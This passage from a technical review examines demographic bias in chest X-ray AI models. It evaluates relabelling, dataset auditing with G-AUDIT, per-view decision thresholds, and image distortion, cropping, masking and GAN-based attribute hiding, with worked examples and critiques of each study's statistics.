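Rafferty and Rajan also trained seven network architectures on each of four datasets and tested every model on all four. Averaged over the six labels, AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 on the training dataset and from 0.48 to 0.90 on the others. At thresholds chosen on the training dataset, many models flagged almost every external image, with sensitivity above 90% and specificity near zero.

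Label errors are unlikely to be the main reason that models trained on MIMIC-CXR had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.58 on CheXpert, since the same program labelled both datasets. CheXzero, which also learned from MIMIC-CXR, did far better on three CheXpert findings in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Differences in how the images were processed could account for some of the drop.

The group results come from internal tests of a DenseNet-161:

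| AUROC | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Men | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Under 40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 40 to 64 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 65 and over | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

In the PadChest images that Rafferty and Rajan used, AUROC was lower for women than for men, and lower for patients over 65 than for those aged 40 to 64. Underrepresentation can't explain these gaps, because women made up 53% of the images and patients over 65 made up 63%. Worse labels for the oldest patients could contribute to the age gap. Chance could also contribute, since only 48 images showed a pneumothorax, and about five of those would have been in the test set.

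### Relabelling and cleaning the data

Developers can correct labels by asking radiologists to reread the images or by running a better program on the reports. Chambon and colleagues released a second set of labels for CheXpert, generated with CheXbert, a neural network that labels reports. CheXbert processes at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and cuts off the rest, so they ran it separately on different sections of each report.

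No one seems to have compared accuracy gaps between groups before and after relabelling a chest X-ray training set. The closest evidence is the experiment in which Jones and Glocker lowered one group's accuracy by adding label errors. Correcting these errors should therefore narrow the gap, but only if one group has more of them. Correcting the test labels could make a gap look larger, as in the last row of the worked example, where the old labels had hidden it.

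Some researchers, including Weng and colleagues, keep one image per patient so that a few people with many X-rays don't dominate the results. This doesn't make a model fairer. Its measured benefit is avoiding the false alarms about bias that Lotfinia and colleagues found when a statistical test treats repeated images from the same patient as independent.

Another step is to remove unusable images. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents tools for checking image quality automatically, developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries. Here too, no one appears to have published a comparison of the gaps between demographic groups before and after cleaning.

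Cleaning can also change which patients remain. Rafferty and Rajan kept only standard back-to-front X-rays with one of their six labels, and dropped some images from the more common classes. This reduced CheXpert from 224,316 images to 14,180, and women's share was 34%, compared with about 40% in the full dataset. If a quality filter mostly rejects portable X-rays, it will remove the patients who were too ill to stand. The model would then perform better on the remaining images than on the hospital's actual patients.

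### Auditing a dataset before training

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that extends the image-only method of *Data AUDIT* (2023) to text and tables. Whitehead reported on the tool in July 2026 in *Johns Hopkins-FDA Team Builds Tool to Catch Hidden Bias in Medical AI*.

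G-AUDIT estimates the utility and detectability of each attribute recorded in a dataset, such as age, sex, hospital or scanner. Utility is how much information the attribute gives about the diagnostic label, and detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut, because a model could infer it from the image and use it to predict the label.

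The usual measure of the information that an attribute A gives about a label Y is mutual information:

I(A; Y) = Σ p(a, y) · log₂ [p(a, y) / (p(a) · p(y))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of attribute and label. It is zero when the two are unrelated. If a developer pools equal numbers of images from CheXpert, where 40.3% show a pleural effusion, and PadChest, where 6.0% do, knowing the hospital gives 0.13 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 0.78. The hospital is also easy to detect. Rafferty and Rajan's network identified which of four datasets an image came from with an overall sensitivity of 98.5%.

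The images Drenkow and colleagues used to test G-AUDIT were 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, not X-rays. They divided the lesions into malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
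| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The highest-risk attributes describe how the photographs were collected. An image's original size can indicate the camera or clinic it came from, and it remained detectable after Drenkow and colleagues resized and cropped all the images to the same dimensions. To estimate the possible harm, they trained models with an artificial attribute whose usefulness they could control. In the worst case, relying on a shortcut as useful as image size would lower the AUROC by about 0.2 when the shortcut no longer held.

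Such a shortcut can harm particular groups even if it doesn't encode race or sex. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers, describes a model that associates cancer with rulers and good cameras because the pictures with those features came from a specialist cancer clinic. The model could fail for people who photograph a lesion with a phone.

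But a low utility score doesn't rule out a large gap between groups. In the earlier example with disease rates of 10% and 17%, knowing a patient's group gives less than 0.01 bits of information about the disease if the groups are the same size. Yet using that information raised one group's false positive rate from 25% to 40%. So the scores for sex and skin colour in the table don't prove that a model would treat those groups equally.

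The tool can also assess only attributes that someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest it could find shortcuts such as chest drains automatically, but the dataset would first need to list which images show a drain. Their experiments identify risks but do not test whether correcting the data narrows the gap between groups.

### Documenting who is in the data

Under the STANDING Together recommendations, an international consensus on health datasets, dataset creators should document which groups a dataset includes, how those groups were recorded, and what is missing. The recommendations also call for developers to check how their models perform in the groups at risk of harm.

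Poor documentation can affect research on bias. Rafferty and Rajan left MIMIC-CXR out of their group comparison because they considered its age and sex data unavailable, although Yang and colleagues used both. Rafferty and Rajan also describe ChestX-ray14 as containing only adults, but Yang and colleagues count 5,402 images of patients aged 18 or under. In April 2026, AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets* reported on a review that checked whether 203 public datasets recorded age and how many children they included.

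Documentation lets others find gaps between demographic groups, which they often can't do for commercial products. But no study here shows that documentation closes those gaps, and it doesn't change the images or labels a model learns from.

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. The number of patients by sex, age or race appeared in 392 studies, but only 77 of those also gave the product's performance for those groups. Race was the least documented. Only 45 studies gave patient numbers by race, and eight of those also gave performance. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report performance by group. Osaka Metropolitan University's September press release about the review, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), wrongly implies that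 all 545 studies reported demographic data.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined documents for products approved in Japan. None reported performance by age, sex or ethnicity, although three gave results for different scanner manufacturers.

Walston and colleagues also calculated how large a gap an overall result can hide. If a group makes up a share x of the sick patients and the overall sensitivity is S, the group's sensitivity can be as low as

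1 − (1 − S) / x.

One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84% in studies where women were 47% of patients. Its sensitivity could be as low as 66% for women, and zero for a group that makes up 14% of the sick patients. These are extreme cases, since the product would have to detect every sick patient outside the group, but they can't be ruled out from the average alone.

Even complete reporting would leave many studies too small to measure a gap. For tuberculosis, Walston and colleagues estimate that a study needs about 139 women and 139 men with the disease to measure a sensitivity near 90% with reasonable precision. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, the study needs about 1,400 women and 1,400 men in total. They suspect that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets are too small. Researchers could combine small studies, but only if each study published its patient numbers and results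 for every group.

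## Accounting for how the X-ray was taken

Image files usually record some acquisition settings, such as the view, the machine model and the X-ray tube voltage. If these settings differ between racial groups and also shift a disease model's scores, correcting for them might narrow a racial gap without requiring patients' race.

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, tested this idea on two popular chest X-ray datasets. Lotter first found that the way an image was taken and processed influences models trained to predict race, partly because of biases in the original clinical data. Lotter then corrected for these technical differences without using demographic information, through a calibration method that Lotfinia and colleagues describe as a separate decision threshold for each X-ray view. This reduced a previously reported underdiagnosis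 gap between racial groups.

### What the view changes

Besides the two frontal views (back-to-front and front-to-back), there is a lateral view, in which the X-ray beam passes through the body from side to side. Doctors usually read it together with a frontal view.

Staff take bedside X-rays from front to back with a portable machine, which enlarges the heart's shadow. The shadow is wider than the heart by a factor of

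D / (D − d),

where D is the distance from the X-ray tube to the detector and d is the distance from the heart to the detector. Suppose a heart is 12 cm wide. With the tube 180 cm from the detector and the heart 8 cm from it, the shadow is 12.6 cm wide. With a portable machine 100 cm from the detector and the heart 16 cm from it, the shadow is 14.3 cm wide. The ribcage looks wider too, so the heart's share of the chest grows by less than these figures suggest.

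The patients also differ. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* examined 112,104 images from ChestX-ray14 and found higher odds of fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart and other common findings in front-to-back images. The difference remained after adjustment for age, sex and other factors. The study attributes it to both imaging effects and sicker patients. This makes the view hard to correct for, because a larger shadow is an artefact but being too ill to stand is real evidence of disease.

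Disease models can pick up on these differences. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained a network to redraw chest X-rays with one visual feature changed at a time, and recorded how each change affected a second network's predictions. Changing the apparent exposure altered the predicted chance of an abnormality, although the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. An expert panel suggested that portable X-rays explain the link, because their exposure varies more and they often show sicker inpatients.

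### Why view use differs between racial groups

Lang and colleagues also examined a network that predicted whether a patient was Black. One feature that affected its predictions was the height of the collarbones, which sit higher relative to the lungs when a patient is lying back for a bedside X-ray. Black patients in the US are hospitalised at higher rates, so the panel expected them to have more bedside X-rays. It therefore expected high collarbones to raise the predicted chance that a patient was Black, but they lowered it.

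One possible explanation is that the hospital used the front-to-back view more often for some racial groups than others. In the Boston images that Lang and colleagues used, this view made up 76% of images for white patients, 72% for Asian patients, 69% for Black patients and 66% for Hispanic patients. The panel's explanation is still a hypothesis, because the method shows which features a network responds to but not why they are linked with race.

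Age could explain the order of the groups. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) reports mean ages in MIMIC-CXR, which comes from the same Boston hospital. The mean age was 63 for white patients, 59 for Asian patients, 55 for Black patients and 50 for Hispanic patients, the same order as the shares of front-to-back images. Older patients are plausibly more likely to need an X-ray in bed. The order could be different at a hospital where Black patients are older or more often admitted as emergencies.

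If a model associates the front-to-back view with disease, it will on average rate patients from a group with fewer such images as healthier. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a tool for describing in words the differences between sets of X-rays, interprets Lotter's result this way. The results of Lotfinia and colleagues for MIMIC-CXR are also consistent with this explanation. White patients had the highest false positive rate for disease in 75 of the 117 models, and Hispanic patients had the lowest in 89.

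### How a threshold for each view can narrow a racial gap

Suppose a model predicts "No Finding" and uses one threshold for all images. It wrongly calls healthy 10% of sick patients with front-to-back X-rays and 40% of those with back-to-front X-rays. Within each view, the rates are the same for every race. These error rates are invented, but the table combines them with the real proportions of each view from Boston.

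| Group | Front-to-back images | False "No Finding", shared threshold | False "No Finding", threshold for each view |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 76% | 17% | 18% |
| Asian | 72% | 18% | 18% |
| Black | 69% | 19% | 18% |
| Hispanic | 66% | 20% | 18% |

To set the new thresholds, the developer separates validation images from patients of all races by view and finds the threshold for each view at which the software wrongly clears 18% of sick patients. The threshold falls for front-to-back images and rises for back-to-front ones. For each new X-ray, the software reads the view from the image file and applies the matching threshold. Neither the developer nor the software uses the patient's race in these steps.

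The gap disappears because each group's error rate is an average over the two views. If s is a group's share of front-to-back images, and f₁ and f₂ are the false positive rates in the front-to-back and back-to-front views, the group's rate is s · f₁ + (1 − s) · f₂. The gap between groups A and B is therefore

(s_A − s_B) · (f₁ − f₂).

Separate thresholds make f₁ equal to f₂, so the gap is zero whatever the groups' view shares are.

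The formula also limits how much the mix of views can explain. In Boston, the share of X-rays taken front to back differs by 7 percentage points between Black and white patients. Even if the model cleared every sick patient in one view and none in the other, this difference would produce a gap of only 7 points. To explain the 6-point gap between Black and white patients that Glocker and colleagues found for "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR, the error rates in the two views would have to differ by about 86 points, which is implausible. The mix of views can therefore explain only part of the gap, unless the view shares differ more among sick patients, the group that matters here, than among all patients.

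A threshold for each view can shrink a gap in a second, less reassuring way. In the earlier example, two groups' scores differ by 0.4, and their false positive rates are 25% and 40%. A stricter threshold that lowers the first group's rate to 5% lowers the second's to 11%, so the gap falls from 15 points to 6 although the scores have not changed. If most of the errors occur in back-to-front images, raising the threshold for that view will narrow the gap there too, but the model will recognise fewer healthy patients.

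In the table's example, the change makes the model miss more sick patients with bedside X-rays, who are often the sickest people in the hospital. The share it wrongly clears rises from 10% to 18%. If disease is more common in front-to-back images, Zhang and colleagues' objection to separate thresholds for racial groups also applies here, because the model may treat patients with the same risk differently. A developer could instead calibrate the scores within each view and then use one risk threshold for both. That would correct distortions caused by the machine, but it would not generally make error rates equal.

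Lang and colleagues suggest another option, training separate models for the two frontal views. Each model would then have fewer training images.

### Race in the pixel counts

Contrast and brightness also depend on how an image was taken and processed. Burns and colleagues tested whether these alone could predict race. They took 298,827 frontal X-rays from three US academic centres and MIMIC-CXR, and kept only the percentage of pixels at each shade of grey in each image. These percentages don't show the shape or position of anything. Decision trees trained on them separated Black patients from all others with an AUROC of 0.77.

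That figure probably overstates how well race can be predicted from the shades of grey. The AUROC was only 0.60 within MIMIC-CXR, and between 0.63 and 0.73 within each of the three centres. Black patients accounted for 18% of MIMIC-CXR's images and about 40% of the others. With these proportions, a model given only whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would reach an AUROC of about 0.63. The pooled model could therefore have gained some of its accuracy by identifying the hospital.

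Burns and colleagues also looked at images from one make and model of machine. A simple neural network using the grey values separated Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC was 0.74 when they used only images taken at one tube voltage, 0.66 when they limited the exposure, and 0.62 when they did both. These changes have no clear direction, and the smaller samples may account for some of them, but the results suggest that tube voltage and exposure do not fully explain how the network could separate the two groups.

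Body build is another possible explanation, because a larger body absorbs more of the beam. Decision trees still separated Black patients from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.68 within each of four body-mass index categories on the same type of machine. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the grey values still contain information about build, because four broad categories can't fully remove it. When Gichoya and colleagues gave networks whole images, the networks predicted race with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of similar body-mass index.

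An obvious response is to normalise the contrast. One method, histogram equalisation, replaces each grey value v with

255 · F(v),

where F(v) is the share of the image's pixels that are as dark as v or darker. The method spreads the pixels almost evenly over the available shades, so every image ends up with nearly the same counts. A model like the one Burns and colleagues built would then have very little to learn from. They did not test this, since they applied no contrast normalisation.

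Normalisation is unlikely to hide race from an ordinary image model, because it changes the shades but preserves their order and leaves every structure in place. When Burns and colleagues trained networks on whole images from a single type of machine, the AUROC for race was 0.99, whether or not they held the voltage and exposure constant. Contrast normalisation may still help if a disease model relies on exposure as a shortcut, but that needs a separate test of the disease model's error rates. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) studied such processing, including local contrast equalisation, in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*.

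### Gaps that remain within one view

The worked example assumed that the model treats every race alike within each view, but real models often don't. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients from the same hospital with the same view, the race gap in false positive rate was still significant in 102 of 117 models, compared with 114 when they matched only the hospital. Setting a separate threshold for each view may change the size of the gap within a view. But all patients within that view still share one threshold, so two groups whose scores differ there can't be given the same error rate this way.

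Matching hospital and age band left a significant gap in 103 models, about as many as matching hospital and view, so age may again be involved. Older patients may have both more disease and more bedside X-rays, so setting a separate threshold for each view could partly act as a rough correction for age. An improvement from separate thresholds therefore does not show that the image's geometry or exposure caused the original gap.

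### When the view is missing or wrong

A hospital can apply a threshold for each view only if it knows the view. If the image file doesn't record it, software has to infer it from the image, and a mistake can lead to a wrong finding. *CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that writes chest X-ray reports and a separate measuring system built on Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that can process images. The measuring system divides the width of the heart by the width of the chest and classifies the heart as enlarged at a ratio of 0.50 or more in a back-to-front image and 0.55 or more in a front-to-back one. For a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs), the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.33.

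These cut-offs apply to a measurement of the body and Lotter's thresholds to a model's score, but both depend on the correct view. When Ranjit and colleagues gave the system the true view, it correctly cleared 99.5% of images without a widened mediastinum. When the system had to work out the view itself, it cleared only 75%. They had created the test labels with the same measurements and cut-offs, so the 99.5% does not show agreement with radiologists, but the drop to 75% does show the harm from misreading the view. If software mistakes a front-to-back image for a back-to-front one, it applies a cut-off that is too low and can raise a false alarm, so a group with more bedside X-rays would get more false alarms. A network trained specifically to recognise the view might make fewer mistakes than a general-purpose model.

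### Using the thresholds at another hospital

Hospitals also differ in which views they take. All the images in VinDr-CXR are back-to-front, so setting a threshold for each view produces a single shared threshold, which can't narrow any gap between groups. The same view can also cover different kinds of patients at different hospitals, because one may use portable machines only in intensive care while another uses them throughout its emergency department.

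Suppose a developer uses the thresholds from the worked example unchanged at a second hospital. The patients and machines are different there, and the model now wrongly clears 10% of sick patients in front-to-back images and 26% in back-to-front ones. If 70% of Black patients and 50% of white patients there have front-to-back images, the overall rates are 15% for Black patients and 18% for white patients, so a gap has reappeared that now disadvantages white patients.

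The second hospital could choose new thresholds using its own images. It would need reliable labels for enough sick patients in each view, but it would not need to record race. Estimating an error rate of 18% to within 3 percentage points would take about 630 sick patients per view. If the gap shrank after refitting, that would show that the procedure works at both hospitals. Showing that the original fix transfers would require a test with the thresholds unchanged.

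## Distorting, cropping and masking the images

Developers can alter X-ray images to try to hide a patient's race, sex or age while keeping the disease visible. If a model uses one of these traits as a shortcut, hiding it should make the model's errors more equal between groups.

### Rotating, slanting, shrinking and bending

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, distorted chest X-rays in four ways, with random settings:

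- rotation by up to 90 degrees in either direction
- shear, which slants the image, by up to 45 degrees in either direction
- shrinking to between 40% and 100% of the original size
- fisheye distortion of fixed strength, which bends the image around a random point.

Ordinary training often distorts images too, but much less. Sutariya and Petersen, for example, rotated theirs by at most 10 degrees. Strong shrinking also removes detail. A chest that was 224 pixels wide covers only 90 when shrunk to 40% of its width, so small signs of disease also become harder to see.

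Wang and colleagues used 194,359 frontal images of Asian, Black and white patients in MIMIC-CXR and trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect ten findings. They tried the distortions in training and at test time, when the software makes 12 distorted copies of each new X-ray and averages their scores. A hospital could therefore use the test-time version with a model it can't retrain.

The distortions made race harder to predict but did not hide it. Networks trained to predict race from ordinary images had an AUROC of 0.94 for Asian patients and 0.95 for both Black and white patients. With distorted images in training and testing, the AUROC fell to 0.71 for Asian patients, 0.83 for Black patients and 0.82 for white patients. The average for four age groups fell from 0.87 to 0.73, but the AUROC for sex stayed at 0.99. Every image had already undergone histogram equalisation, so the high AUROCs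 for race from ordinary images also confirm that evening out the contrast does not hide race.

Disease models trained on distorted images also encoded less demographic information. Wang and colleagues froze each disease model and trained a new last layer to predict patients' traits from its features, and this worked less well for the models trained on distorted images. Those models' average AUROC for the ten findings was also lower, at 0.724 instead of 0.744.

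### Small changes in the group gaps

The study's headline result is that distorted training images reduced the gap in error rate by 5% between race groups (0.3 percentage points), 14% between age groups (2.9 points) and 22% between the sexes (0.6 points). The percentages are relative reductions, and the figures in parentheses are absolute.

| Groups | Gap in | Ordinary images | Distorted in training | Distorted at test time | Distorted in both |
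|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Error rate | 0.055 | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.052 |
| Race | AUROC | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Age | Error rate | 0.208 | 0.179 | 0.181 | 0.163 |
| Age | AUROC | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.112 |
| Sex | Error rate | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Sex | AUROC | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

The 95% intervals are far wider than these changes. For the race gap in error rate, the interval was 0.010 to 0.100 with ordinary images and 0.007 to 0.097 with distorted training images. For age, the intervals were −0.060 to 0.476 and −0.040 to 0.397. A gap between the best and worst groups can't be negative, so the intervals are presumably rough. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real change, because both models were tested on the same patients, but the main results don't include a test of the difference between them.

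Distortion in training also increased the AUROC gaps for age and sex, which new thresholds can't correct.

The error rate is a poor measure of fairness between groups with different amounts of disease. It is the share of all images that the model gets wrong:

error rate = π · FNR + (1 − π) · FPR,

where π is the share of the group with the disease. Suppose a model misses 50% of sick patients and flags 10% of healthy ones in every group. Its error rate is 14% in a group where 10% have the disease and 26% in a group where 40% do. Part of the age gap of 0.208 could arise this way, since older patients have more disease.

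The results for sex also fit poorly with the proposed explanation, because the gap in error rate shrank most for sex in relative terms, even though networks could still recognise it almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues chose each model's thresholds to maximise a weighted F1 score, so retraining could have changed the thresholds as well as the features. Changing only the old model's thresholds might have had a similar effect.

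Wang and colleagues compared distortion with six other methods, including dropping images to balance the groups and training a separate model for each group. No method was best on every measure.

### Whether CheXpert was an external test

Wang and colleagues report that their results for demographic encoding on 134,300 CheXpert images were similar to their main ones, but they do not say whether they tested the Boston models on these Stanford images or trained new models on them. They call the images an external validation set, which would normally mean that they tested the Boston models. However, they list the CheXpert results alongside those for another network and for a network without pretrained weights, both of which required new training.

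If the researchers retrained the models on CheXpert, the result shows that the procedure can work at a second hospital, but not that a model trained on distorted images in Boston keeps its smaller gaps between groups at Stanford. The main article gives no CheXpert figures for these gaps, so it can't support either claim about fairness.

### The brain scans

Wang and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using 1,195 brain MRI scans from 272 people. They used milder distortions, with rotation of at most 10 degrees and shrinking to no less than 80%. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.56 for predicting sex and from 0.66 to 0.54 for predicting whether a person was over 75. The gap in error rate fell from 0.273 to 0.128 between age groups and from 0.258 to 0.178 between the sexes.

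These reductions of 53% and 31% are much larger than those for X-rays, but the test set had only 243 scans. If it included the same share of the study's participants as of its scans, those scans came from about 55 people. With 27 people in each group and a true error rate of 30% for both women and men, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 percentage points. Sex was not significantly related to Alzheimer's disease in these data, so it would have been of little use to the network as a shortcut. About 91% of the participants were white, and the researchers did not compare race groups.

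### Cropping, masking and local contrast

Sutariya and Petersen tested three gentler ways to process chest X-rays:

- Masking blacks out everything outside the lungs. Software outlines the lungs, and the researchers expanded the outline by 60 pixels on an image 1,024 pixels wide, to keep the tissue around the lungs and heart.
- Cropping cuts the image to a rectangle that contains both lungs. It removes the edges of the picture without creating an artificial outline inside it.
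- Local contrast equalisation (known as CLAHE) divides the image into small tiles and evens out the shades in each. It limits how much any shade can be stretched, so that noise does not become prominent, and then blends neighbouring tiles.

They trained DenseNet-121 networks on 34,400 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR, one per patient, with five random seeds. They then tested the networks on 1,430 other images from Boston and 51,627 from CheXpert, processed like the training images. To measure how strongly each disease network encoded race, they froze the network and trained a new layer to predict race. Because they trained only this layer to predict race, their AUROCs for race are near 0.6, while networks that Wang and colleagues trained specifically for that task reached about 0.95.

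| Processing | Race prediction, Boston / Stanford | Disease AUROC, Boston / Stanford | Mean race gap in disease AUROC, Boston / Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 / 0.623 | 0.764 / 0.742 | 0.033 / 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.630 / 0.566 | 0.759 / 0.696 | 0.032 / 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.641 / 0.593 | 0.763 / 0.738 | 0.035 / 0.068 |
| Local contrast | 0.642 / 0.624 | 0.765 / 0.738 | 0.028 / 0.071 |

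At Stanford, cropping reduced both race prediction and the race gap, and the AUROC for disease barely changed. This external result is encouraging for such a simple method, which does not require knowing patients' race. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce the risk of racial bias without making the model less accurate.

In Boston, however, cropping reduced neither race prediction nor the gap. The results may differ between the hospitals because of how the researchers measured the information about race in the model's features. They used Stanford's CheXpert images only for testing, so the layer that predicts race was presumably trained on Boston images. Race prediction could be lower at Stanford because this layer worked less well on Stanford's images, even if the features still contained as much information about race. Training a new layer on Stanford's features would show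 whether they contained less.

Results from the other methods also weaken the case that hiding race narrows the gap. Masking reduced race prediction the most at Stanford, but the race gap did not shrink. Local contrast equalisation left race prediction unchanged, yet the gap shrank almost as much as with cropping.

Chance could explain many of these differences. For the Boston test set, Sutariya and Petersen sampled 35 images with each finding from each of four race groups. If a group has 35 images with a finding and about 320 without it, an AUROC near 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.05. The average gaps in Boston differed by at most 0.007 between methods. The Stanford test set is much larger, but it still has few images for some groups and findings. The researchers report no confidence intervals or significance test for the gaps at either hospital.

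Their model trained on unprocessed images already included several safeguards, such as mild distortions and a preference for images with more recorded diseases, so cropping might help more where developers have taken fewer precautions. The study does not report false positive or false negative rates, so we can't tell whether cropping changed a gap at the decision threshold.

### What a lung mask removes and what it leaves

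Masking can lower accuracy because some signs of chest disease lie outside the lungs, such as in the heart or in fluid around them. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained DenseNet-121 models on full PadChest images, on images showing only the lungs, or on images with the lungs blacked out. The masks followed either the exact outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them.

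When models trained on full images received only the exact lung area, their AUROC fell to about 0.5 or below for pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue and pleural effusion. Keeping a rectangle around the lungs instead of their exact outline restored much of the performance. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) likewise found that tight masks consistently lowered performance on ChestX-ray14, while looser masks lowered it less.

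Models could also detect disease when the lungs were hidden. Sourget and colleagues trained some models on images with a black rectangle over the lungs. On similarly masked images, these models still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for each of the five findings. A simple model given only birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.60 to 0.77, depending on the finding. A radiology resident who examined images without the lungs found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease. The networks must therefore have used information that the resident did not recognise as a sign of disease, and some of it may have been shortcuts. In one example, a pacemaker raised a model's score for an enlarged heart.

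Models trained on full PadChest images had an AUROC of 0.72 for an enlarged heart when tested on full images from ChestX-ray14. Models trained only on the rectangle around the lungs reached 0.67, and those trained only on the exact lung area reached 0.58. This comparison is unfair to masking, because the models trained on masked images were tested on full images, which they had not seen in training. Sutariya and Petersen masked their test images as well and still found a loss at the second hospital. Sourget and colleagues did not measure gaps between patient groups.

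Masking an image does not hide which hospital it came from. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), a network that could see only the heart and lungs identified the source dataset with 98.96% accuracy. A model trained on pooled data could therefore still use the hospital as a shortcut.

### A pipeline for lung nodules

Combining several kinds of processing may help a model work at another hospital. Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Debiasing Technique for Lung Nodule Chest X-ray Datasets*, equalised the contrast of a Japanese collection of 247 images, cut out and cropped the lungs, and used a neural network to make the ribs fainter. They also dropped the nodule images that their models most often got wrong, until there were as many images with nodules as without.

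The full pipeline reached 89% accuracy on an external dataset, while models trained with contrast equalisation alone did not generalise. Cutting out the lungs without suppressing the ribs made the results worse. But every image in the external dataset came from a patient with a nodule, so the 89% is a sensitivity, and a model that flagged every image would have scored 100%. The study therefore shows that processing can change how many nodules a model finds elsewhere, but it could not measure false alarms on this dataset. It also did not measure gaps between demographic groups, which better overall performance would not necessarily narrow.

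### Redrawing X-rays to hide age and sex

Image-editing neutralisers try to hide a trait by redrawing the whole X-ray. Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, adapted a design that Hu and colleagues had published in 2024. One network, the generator, compresses an X-ray and redraws it with a chosen sex or age. A second network, the discriminator, tries to recognise redrawn images and checks whether they show the chosen trait. The generator learns to minimise

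100 · L_rec + 10 · L_cls + L_adv.

L_rec is large when the new image differs from the original, L_cls when the new image does not show the chosen trait, and L_adv when the discriminator classifies it as artificial. A setting α controls the strength of the edit. At α = 0 the trait stays the same, at α = 1 it becomes the opposite, and at α = 0.5 it is meant to be neutral.

Solomon and colleagues substituted a vision transformer for the part of the generator that reads the image. In ChestX-ray14, neutral editing lowered the AUROC for recognising sex from 0.997 to 0.83, and for recognising whether a patient was 60 or older from 0.94 to 0.80. At α = 1, the AUROC for sex fell to 0.016. An AUROC this close to zero means the network almost always ranked women and men the wrong way round, so reversing its answers would identify sex almost perfectly. The edited images therefore still contained information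 about sex, although the researchers describe almost all of it as removed.

This also suggests that the network used to check the edits was not trained on edited images labelled with patients' true sex. If it had been, it would have learned to reverse its predictions. A disease model, however, is trained on the edited images, so it might detect traces of sex or age that the checking network missed.

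Hiding age or sex in the images had little effect on the gaps between groups. Across 15 findings, the median AUROC gap between age groups stayed about the same (0.052 before editing and 0.053 after), and the median gap between the sexes fell from 0.031 to 0.026. The average AUROC for disease fell from 0.80 to 0.78 after editing for sex and to 0.76 after editing for age. The median AUROC in the worse-off age group fell from 0.731 to 0.698.

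Hu and colleagues reported much better results with the original design, with AUROC gaps of 0.022 for age and 0.006 for sex and a disease AUROC of about 0.81. When Solomon and colleagues reran it, the gaps were also small (0.019 and 0.022), but the disease AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. Solomon and colleagues had to rewrite a missing part of the code, so their failure may not reflect the original method.

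The experiment covered only ChestX-ray14 and used one random seed for the new design. Solomon and colleagues had planned to use four datasets but ran short of computing time. ChestX-ray14 doesn't record race, so the experiment can't show whether editing would narrow a race gap. It also included no test at another hospital.

### When hiding a trait makes errors more equal

Making race harder to predict narrows a gap only if the model was using race and that caused the gap. In the earlier example, 10% of group A and 17% of group B have the disease. At the shared threshold, patients with the same visible signs have a risk of about 9% in group A and about 15% in group B. A model that can identify each patient's group with certainty can give each patient the right risk.

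Now suppose image processing leaves the model only 80% sure of each patient's group. It averages the two risks with weights of 80% and 20%, and its estimates become about 10% and 14%. If it is sure of the group with probability q, the difference between its estimates is

(2q − 1) · (r_B − r_A),

where r_A and r_B are the two true risks. The difference disappears when q is 0.5. The groups' error rates at a shared threshold then move closer together, although the risk estimates become less accurate because the true risks still differ.

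This kind of use shifts a whole group's scores but has little effect on the ranking within the group. AUROC gaps are therefore a poor test of whether hiding race worked, yet Sutariya and Petersen report only those gaps. The most relevant support comes from Wang and colleagues, who reduced the gaps in both sensitivity and false positive rate for edema (fluid in the lungs) by distorting the training images. That result covers only one finding, at the training hospital.

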